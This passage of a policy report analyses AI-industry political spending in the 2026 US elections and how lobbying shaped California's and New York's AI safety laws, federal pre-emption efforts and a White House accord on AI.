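It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is behind the network. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a third of the disclosed money, but that doesn't make the network an arm of the company. Brockman has said that the donation was personal, and in June 2026 OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group represents its views. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. Brockman told them in a message that June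 that the super PAC had become a distraction and that he and his wife had no plans to give more. By mid-2026 the network seems to have been an embarrassment to OpenAI.

### Why the totals differ

| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The network, August 2025 | The sum it said at its launch that it would put into politics |
| $125 million | The network, January 2026 | What it said that it and its affiliates, including non-profits, had raised in the second half of 2025 |
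| $50.3 million | FEC filing, January 2026 | What the main super PAC raised in 2025 |
| More than $140 million | The network, April 2026 | What it said that it and its affiliates had raised so far |
| $75.8 million | Citation Needed, July 2026 | Donations to three of the super PACs |
| $80.8 million | Citation Needed, November 2026 | The same, but apparently with a $5 million transfer counted twice |

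The largest gap is in the figures for 2025. The main super PAC's $50.3 million and the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale add up to about $51 million. The other $74 million of the announced $125 million does not appear in any of the super PACs' filings for that year.

The network said it had $70 million on hand at the end of 2025, but its three super PACs reported just under $50 million between them. If both statements are true, the other $20 million or so must have been in Build American AI or another group that doesn't disclose donors.

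Money promised but not yet paid could explain most of the rest. The network had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half of it in 2026, and Andreessen and Horowitz paid a second $25 million in February 2026. If the network counted both later instalments as already raised, that would explain another $50 million. The remaining $24 million would be close to the amount that seems to have been held outside the super PACs. This is a guess, because the network has not published a breakdown, but the figures fit it well.

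They also suggest the total of more than $140 million was too high. The network told the New York Times in February that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter, but it never came. If the total included that money, the network never had $140 million.

Transfers cause a smaller error. Think Big took in $5.5 million in 2025, but $5 million of this came from the main super PAC, which had already reported it as a donation. The tracker's November total seems to count that $5 million twice. Without the duplicate, the total is just under $76 million, the same as in July. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* (2026) avoids this problem by listing transfers in a separate column.

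The corrected total also shows that the super PACs disclosed almost no new outside money after February 2026. For the rest of the campaign, they relied on money a few people had already given.

The network spent $37.3 million for and against candidates in 50 races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network finished with just over $20 million in the bank, though the tracker shows no cash remaining, probably because of a gap in its data. The other roughly $18 million of the disclosed donations presumably went on polling, consultants, other running costs and state politics.

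AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, a little under half of it by Leading the Future. The rest includes spending by Public First, the rival network that favours stronger safeguards. Much larger figures have circulated. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by June, but only $54 million spent. The headline of *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) puts AI companies' midterm spending in the hundreds of millions, though spending on federal races was far lower.

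### The Delaware companies

The public can see who gave to the super PACs, but not who did most of their work. The Intercept reported in October 2026 that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), American Mission had spent $17.4 million through Summit Ridge Media Group and Think Big had spent $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants, a total of $38.7 million.

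Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC about the two companies in May, when the sums were much smaller. It found that both were registered on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and neither seemed to have any clients apart from the network's Florida committee.

The super PACs nevertheless reported paying them for an unusually wide range of services. Lantern supposedly handled research, polling, television and print advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. Campaign Legal Center thinks other firms did the work and the two companies passed the money on to them.

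Federal law requires a super PAC to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, it doesn't have to name a contractor's suppliers if the contractor is a separate business, negotiates at arm's length and expects to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail this test. It cites Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate who paid one firm through another to hide a connection with the white supremacist David Duke. The FEC treated that as a violation.

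The network says its tactics are legal, and a 2022 FEC case gives that claim some support. Three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about another committee, taking the narrower view that a committee must name the final recipient only when the first recipient is a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center considers that view wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court.

The evidence against the two companies is circumstantial but fairly strong, because new firms with no public presence rarely offer a dozen specialised services. Finding out whom they paid would take an investigation, and as of October the FEC had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

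The arrangement hides the contractors, not the donors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the contractors may not want publicity for working against AI rules, or may fear losing business for helping both parties, since politicians press consultants to choose a side. Hiding contractors makes it harder to check whether a super PAC shares a consultant with a candidate's campaign, which could be a sign of illegal coordination.

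Most of Build American AI's funds probably came directly from donors whom it doesn't have to name. The $38.7 million, the $3 million for Florida and the $34 million that the network still reported holding in October add up to almost exactly what the super PACs had raised. The dates don't match perfectly, but little of the disclosed money can have gone to Build American AI. NOTUS reports that the main super PAC gave the group $5 million in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the balances.

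### Meta and the White House's allies

Meta focused on the states. In August 2025 it announced a super PAC for California, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and a month later it launched the American Technology Excellence Project for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had budgeted $65 million for state elections. The company had also created two more super PACs, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, and was starting with races in Texas and Illinois.

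This is company money, whereas most of Leading the Future's came from individuals. It could also fund many races, because a seat in a state legislature usually costs far less to contest than one in Congress. But the $65 million was a budget, so it isn't directly comparable to the $37.3 million that Leading the Future spent.

Meta also complains about inconsistent state rules, but its super PACs try to elect state legislators who won't pass them. Leading the Future mainly wants Congress to set AI rules instead of the states, although it also planned from the start to work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

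A third group, Innovation Council Action, is closer to President Trump. It is an advocacy group backed by White House adviser David Sacks, and it planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to help. Leading the Future broadly agreed with Sacks about regulation, but NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House was annoyed with the network, which had said it would support candidates from both parties.

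### The case for one national rulebook

The donors argue that a rule in one large state can affect an AI product everywhere, because developers usually offer the same model in every state. If fifty states each wrote their own definitions, reporting duties and penalties, a company would have to track them all or follow the strictest nationwide. The industry says this would slow development and help China.

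Competition with China has been central to the network's message since its launch. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprints the launch announcement, which describes the network's mission as keeping the United States ahead in AI. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said the wrong policies would put America's economic strength and national security at risk. Vlasto and Moffatt described their opponents as a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and keep American workers from benefiting.

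Andreessen and Horowitz also argued in a 2024 essay, *The Little Tech Agenda*, that complicated rules protect big companies, because they can afford the lawyers and lobbyists that regulation demands and start-ups cannot. On this view, strict AI laws would entrench the companies that the public worries about most.

The argument about conflicting laws is serious because differences between state laws do cost companies money without necessarily making anyone safer. But the risk of fifty different sets of rules may be smaller than the donors suggest. The two most important state laws on advanced AI, California's and New York's, became more alike when Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to revise New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, before she signed it.

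Those laws are also a poor example of harm to start-ups, because their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Laws on how businesses use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending can affect companies of almost any size, so the worry about small firms makes more sense for them.

### What regulation would they accept?

Leading the Future says that it wants regulation. Vlasto told CNBC that it supports a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposes state laws (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes three Democrats the network endorsed in May 2026, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation for reasons such as privacy, security, jobs or the environment.

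In December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz published a more detailed proposal for a federal law that would punish harmful uses of AI, protect children and require developers to publish basic facts about their models. States could still act against harmful uses within their borders, but the federal government would set the rules for developing models. A state could prosecute someone who commits fraud with AI, for example, but might not be able to require safety tests before a company releases a model.

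The RAISE Act is the best test of whether the network objects to all rules or only to state ones. The network supported the final law, after Hochul had weakened the reporting requirements and reduced the penalties. It then spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. Since the network supported a state law, it can't object to all rules or to state regulation as such. The strength of the rules seems to have mattered more than which government wrote them.

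Endorsing a law that is certain to take effect is easy, though, and the donors' record before the network existed suggests they want fewer rules. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years and contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate removed it after objections from both parties.

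That proposal was an extreme form of pre-emption, meaning a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. A "national framework" could mean a similar ban or a demanding federal law. NOTUS calls the phrase an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. That doesn't describe everything the network has said, but it is an understandable reading after 2025.

Even Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told CNBC that pre-emption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The two networks therefore disagree mostly about how much a federal law must require of AI companies before it could replace state laws.

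## Who pays for the campaign in favour of AI regulation?

Public First is the main network that spends in favour of AI regulation. Its largest known backer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, on condition that none of it goes towards influencing elections. Most of the network's election spending came from donors whose names are not public. Philanthropies had already been funding AI safety research and policy work for about a decade. Critics accuse the philanthropies of manufacturing alarm, and Anthropic of using that alarm to burden its rivals.

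### How Public First works

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up Public First to counter Leading the Future a few months after that group began, and copied its structure. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third, also called Public First, mostly collects donations for the other two.

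According to The Texas Tribune, Public First Action wants states to keep their power to regulate AI and wants legal protection for employees who expose dangerous activity at AI companies. It also wants to require developers of advanced models to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing.

The Public First network sometimes supports candidates who don't share all its aims. Defending Our Values spent about $905,000 supporting Alexandra Mealer, a Texas Republican. Mealer told the Tribune that she wanted uniform rules across the country and hoped to help write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, which is close to what Public First exists to prevent. The network presumably thinks it needs Republican allies, even if they disagree with it on some points.

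Public First Action also tries to change opinion directly, through a campaign to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Public First Action said on 30 June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then and gave another $20 million three weeks later. If the group had already received the full $80 million, the second gift brought its total above $100 million, with at most two-fifths coming from Anthropic. But the $80 million is the group's own figure, and such totals can include money that donors have only promised, as Leading the Future's probably did.

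### Anthropic's gifts and the unnamed donors

Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action on 12 February, without mentioning any condition on its use in elections. When it announced the second on 21 July, it said that both were only for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

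The condition matters less than it may seem to, because if Anthropic pays for Public First Action's staff, polling and policy work, the group can send more of its other donations to the super PACs. Public education can also come close to campaigning, as it can for Build American AI.

The condition also does not apply to personal donations by Anthropic's employees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May 2026, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave just under $1 million a month later. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, gave $600,000 across the three super PACs.

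Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, lists $34.1 million raised by the three committees by 30 September on its pages *Public First* (2026), *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). About $4.4 million of that is money the Public First super PAC passed to the other two, so the total without this double counting is $29.7 million. Public First Action gave $24.3 million of the $29.7 million, more than four-fifths, and Anthropic's employees gave about $3.4 million.

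If the network respected Anthropic's condition, that $24.3 million came from other donors, whom the public cannot identify. Some may be Anthropic employees or investors, or none may have any link to the company. Citation Needed's *Networks* describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. The company is the largest known donor, but it seems to have given less than half of the total, and if its condition was respected, its corporate gifts paid for none of the election spending.

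Transformer criticised this arrangement in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, when the sum was only $5.5 million. The article points out that Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue but hides its own donors, while Leading the Future's super PACs name theirs. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard", which is true of Washington but doesn't answer the complaint. The criticism is more credible because Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from AI safety donors.

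### The philanthropies

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese, who studies the field's funding, estimated that it had granted about $336 million for AI safety by mid-2023, and it has given a good deal more since.

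Much of this money pays for technical research, but some has built policy expertise in Washington. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Biden administration on AI. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Energy Foundation paid for much the same kind of expertise.

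Another large gift went to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that wants far stricter limits on AI than Anthropic does. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute digital coins that it valued at about $665 million.

In October 2025 ten foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, launched a newer coalition, Humanity AI, and committed $500 million over five years. It covers democracy, education, work, culture and security, so much of its money will go to projects that have little to do with catastrophic risk or with any bill.

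Charities may lobby within limits but may not support or oppose candidates, so these grants could not lawfully have paid for the super PACs' advertising in 2026. But Moskovitz can give his own money to a super PAC, and Coefficient Giving has worked with an affiliated advocacy fund that has more freedom than a charity. Without a list of Public First Action's donors, outsiders can't tell whether the people behind the philanthropies also paid for the election campaign.

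### The accusation of regulatory capture

Economists sometimes explain restrictive laws as the work of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they would profit from selling alcohol illegally. Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay on his firm's website. His bootleggers are AI executives who would gain if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software. He also wrote that anyone who takes a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger.

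In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on his fears about AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to govern.

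Andreessen and Sacks both invest in technology companies, so they have interests of their own. But Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker and is a harsh critic of Andreessen's firm, reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic. She argues in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that Anthropic's efforts often "disadvantage competitors rather than protect the public".

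### Did donors create the concern?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in 2023 that effective altruists, donors and researchers who try to do the most good with their money, had spent half a billion dollars building the field. Philanthropy did build much of the profession, and many of the people who now draft AI safety bills learned the subject in jobs that these donors paid for.

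The worry about AI is much older than the campaign. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy had funded the organisation behind the statement, but that funding is very unlikely to explain why the three company heads signed it.

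Public unease about AI also has sources that these donors did little to promote. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed a data centre being built in their area, mainly because of its effects on the environment and quality of life. But unease doesn't necessarily decide how people vote. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance.

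The donors probably had more influence over which worries reached legislators. A voter who dislikes data centres would be unlikely to ask for safety reports on advanced models, but specialists in catastrophic risk would ask for them, and philanthropy paid many of those specialists' salaries.

### Does Anthropic want to burden its rivals?

Anthropic denies that it supports these policies for its own benefit. When it announced its first gift, the company said the policies meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. In October 2025, Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also noted that California's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts smaller companies.

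This answers the charge about start-ups well, but the charge about large competitors less completely. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, so a law requiring this would cost it little extra, while a rival that does less would have to spend more. In July 2026 Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both policies have serious security arguments in their favour, but they would also hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic.

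Public First's leaders respond mainly by citing public opinion. Carson said in June that the political risk now lies in ignoring public demand for safeguards. Public support is a good reason for a politician to back a rule, but it doesn't explain why a company backs one.

Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, sees Leading the Future as a response to Anthropic. He told Rogelberg that the contest might not have happened without Anthropic's work on state laws. Cohen said that Leading the Future had motivated his gift to Public First. If both are right, some of the money on each side was given in response to the other. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's gifts together with those of OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, more than $180 million in all, as one industry's attempt to buy influence.

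Many of Anthropic's positions fit both self-interest and conviction, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where the two conflict. A company that wanted protection from competitors should favour licences and paperwork that small firms can't afford, and should resist powers that might stop its own products. In July, Anthropic said that governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. As a leading developer, it would be among the first companies to face such a power. This counts against the simplest version of the charge that Anthropic supports regulation to protect itself from competitors, though endorsing a tough law carries little risk while Congress is unlikely to pass one. The changes Anthropic seeks in bills that might pass are a better test.

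Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems can cause accidents, in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. That makes it hard to believe that he invented the concern to sell Claude. But Anthropic is valued at close to $1 trillion, and its investors and employees may support a policy for other reasons.

People who work for Anthropic's competitors gave Public First's super PACs about $355,000, most of it from an engineer at Google DeepMind and the rest from staff at Meta and OpenAI. These donors would seem to gain nothing if their own employers faced higher costs. The donations are weak evidence of support without a financial motive, because the sum is small and researchers often change employers, so some of the donors may own Anthropic shares.

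Internal documents would be far more informative. Historians know that the Global Climate Coalition's own scientists rejected the contrarians' arguments because a memo survives. A private Anthropic paper that judged a safety rule by its effect on OpenAI's costs would support Sacks, while one that recommended a rule despite a large loss of revenue would support Amodei. Until such a document appears, a mixture of motives is the most likely explanation, as it was for many of the climate counter-movement's donors.

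### The two sides' money compared

Independent expenditures are the fairest basis for comparing the two networks, because both must report them to the FEC under the same rules. Leading the Future spent about 1.4 times as much on them as Public First over the whole 2026 election.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures, 2026 election, as reported by about 1 December | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
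| Donations to the super PACs from outside them, to 30 September | about $76 million | $29.7 million |
| Part of those donations with a named original donor | nearly all | about $5 million |
| Total the network says it has raised | more than $140 million (April) | more than $80 million (June) |
| Spending by the non-profit arm on advertising about issues | not public | not public |

The gap was smaller for much of the year. In early July, Citation Needed put Leading the Future at $24.7 million and Public First at $20.8 million. A wider count by Transformer, which Rogelberg cites, put the side that favours regulation ahead in late June, by nearly $28 million to $22 million. That count included other groups on that side, several of which had spent heavily on Alex Bores's campaign in New York.

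Comparisons of fundraising are less reliable. In October, Citation Needed's *Public First* listed $12.9 million in combined donations to the network's super PACs but $23.3 million in spending, so the donations figure must have left out much of what Public First Action sent them. Using that figure would make Leading the Future's fundraising look almost six times as large as theirs.

Several large sums are missing from both networks' columns. Meta's $65 million budget for state elections would add to the side that wants lighter rules. Some people at AI companies also give directly to parties and candidates. For example, Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Tom Brown of Anthropic has begun to support Republican causes, though such gifts may have nothing to do with AI policy.

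Philanthropic grants are the hardest funding to classify. Adding all of Coefficient Giving's AI grants to Public First's total could make the advocates of regulation look much richer than their opponents, but it would repeat the mistake of counting the Nature Conservancy's land purchases as climate campaigning. A grant for research into how neural networks work is not political spending, while one that trains congressional staff to understand AI bills is closer to it. A fair count that included the training grants would also need to include what AI companies spend on policy staff and outside research, which the companies don't publish.

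## What has industry lobbying done to AI bills?

Industry pressure helped narrow AI legislation in California and New York, although both governors gave other reasons. The original bills would have barred companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous AI models. The final laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In Congress, the industry failed in its most ambitious effort, which was to stop states from regulating AI at all. The European Union passed a much broader law and then moved to postpone part of it.

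### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to stop advanced AI from causing mass deaths or comparable damage. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

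OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed California's SB 1047, while xAI supported it and Anthropic hesitated before supporting it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Local News Matters reported that more than 130 start-up founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could kill the state's technology industry. The Center for AI Safety and two of the field's best-known researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported the bill.

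Wiener amended the bill heavily in August 2024, partly along lines that Anthropic had proposed. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, lists the changes. The state could no longer fine a company just for breaking the rules, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers had to take "reasonable care" that a model was safe instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that it was. The amendments also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements.

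A few amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans, with some redactions, and auditors would have faced binding rules and penalties for lying. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, which backed the bill, so he had reason to present the amendments as sensible improvements. But the list fits the text that the legislature passed, and on balance the amendments clearly loosened the requirements on developers.

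Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when they did harmless things, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

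Newsom's argument from evidence resembles one that companies had made. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes a letter in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic told California that the young science of testing AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Newsom didn't necessarily take the idea from Anthropic. The company supported the bill by then, and many people with no stake in an AI company also thought the science was immature.

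### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the group called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections in its June 2025 report. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's work.

SB 53 required less from the start, and amendments narrowed it further. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft that applied to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue and used outside assessments. The draft required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to keep that ability. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that amendments in early September removed the audits and limited the bill to the state's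 biggest technology companies. Smaller developers could also disclose less detail about safety, a change that Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* attributes partly to the industry.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His main objection to SB 1047 was that its size threshold would miss small, specialised models that could be dangerous. That objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The size threshold therefore can't have decided the veto. It probably mattered more that SB 53 lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 also had the support of a report that Newsom had commissioned.

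The companies were friendlier this time. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reports that Meta called the law "a positive step" and that OpenAI was pleased with it, though neither had openly championed it. But GovTech lists both companies among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. These accounts can both be true, since a company can fight a bill and then welcome the law.

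Trade associations took a harder line than their members. The Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the large AI companies, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Those companies' dues helped pay for the opposition, as some oil companies' dues had in 2009.

*It's Round 2 in California* reports that OpenAI asked California to accept voluntary federal testing, or compliance with the EU's code of practice for AI, in place of the state's own requirements. OpenAI got a much narrower exception in SB 53, which lets a developer report serious incidents under federal rules if the state judges those rules to be at least roughly as strict as its own. The rest of the law still applies.

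### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through the California legislature. Like SB 1047, the RAISE Act would have required yearly audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not veto it. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators then pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, to revise it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) explains that these amendments can fix drafting errors quickly, but can also gut a law without the bad headlines a veto would bring. Journalists are less likely to cover a complicated revision.

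Hochul's first proposal replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. They negotiated some of their own provisions back in, and Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed revisions on 27 March 2026. The table compares the two states' bills, relying mainly on the text of SB 1047 and, for the others, on the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

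| Provision | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose models cost over $100 million to train | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those spending over $100 million in total on computing for such models | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
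| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

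Some of New York's revisions made the law stronger. The original counted a disaster as critical if it killed or seriously injured 100 people, and the revised version lowered that threshold to more than 50. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, a power that California's regulator lacks. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, said in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) that it was now the strongest such law in the country. That may be true, but only because SB 1047 never became law.

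The switch from computing costs to revenue could exempt some developers of advanced models. City & State points out that a company can raise billions from investors and build such models while earning very little. Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenues, so the version closer to the industry's wishes is more likely to exempt them, even though the industry regularly warns that strict rules would help China.

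Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, says that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul's own explanation was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). That would have been a good reason to define the audits and the release ban more precisely, but it is a weaker reason to delete them.

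Hochul's approach brought to New York the concessions that companies had already won in California. A better argument for it is one the industry often makes, that conflicting state laws are costly. But a legislator in a third state who wants mandatory audits will now hear that neither California nor New York requires them.

### Congress and the White House

The ten-year ban on state AI rules that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. State attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors objected. Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

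Supporters tried again that November to pass pre-emption, this time by adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the bill if it included pre-emption. The final version left it out.

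President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

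In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law and urged Congress to override state rules. That month, Cooley advised its clients that the California and New York laws would stay in force until Congress or the courts acted.

The industry's record in Congress is poor for a group with so much money. One reason may be that, as Baumgartner found, whoever defends existing policy has an advantage. On pre-emption, the companies want to change the law and the states are defending it. Under the proposals, members of Congress would also have taken powers away from their own states without showing voters what they would get in return.

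But the campaign for pre-emption may have had effects even when it failed. A governor who expects a federal lawsuit has an extra reason to prefer a mild law that resembles another state's. There is no public evidence that this influenced Hochul, though the timing makes it plausible.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

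The accord revives the idea of audits, which both California and New York had dropped. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in who could enforce them. Under that bill, California's attorney general could have demanded the full audit report and sought penalties against an auditor who knowingly misrepresented the facts. The accord is voluntary. A company that breaks it faces embarrassment, perhaps the president's displeasure, and possibly a claim that it deceived its customers, but no law would require it to keep using an auditor.

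The accord also does not replace the state laws, because it is a promise between companies and the White House, and only a valid federal law or rule can override them. The companies will still have to comply with California's law, which has applied since January 2026, and the revised RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the auditors are due. The accord could still become an argument for pre-emption if its supporters say that federal oversight already exists. After the 2024 veto, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener quoted him as saying that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

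### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is much broader than either state's. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

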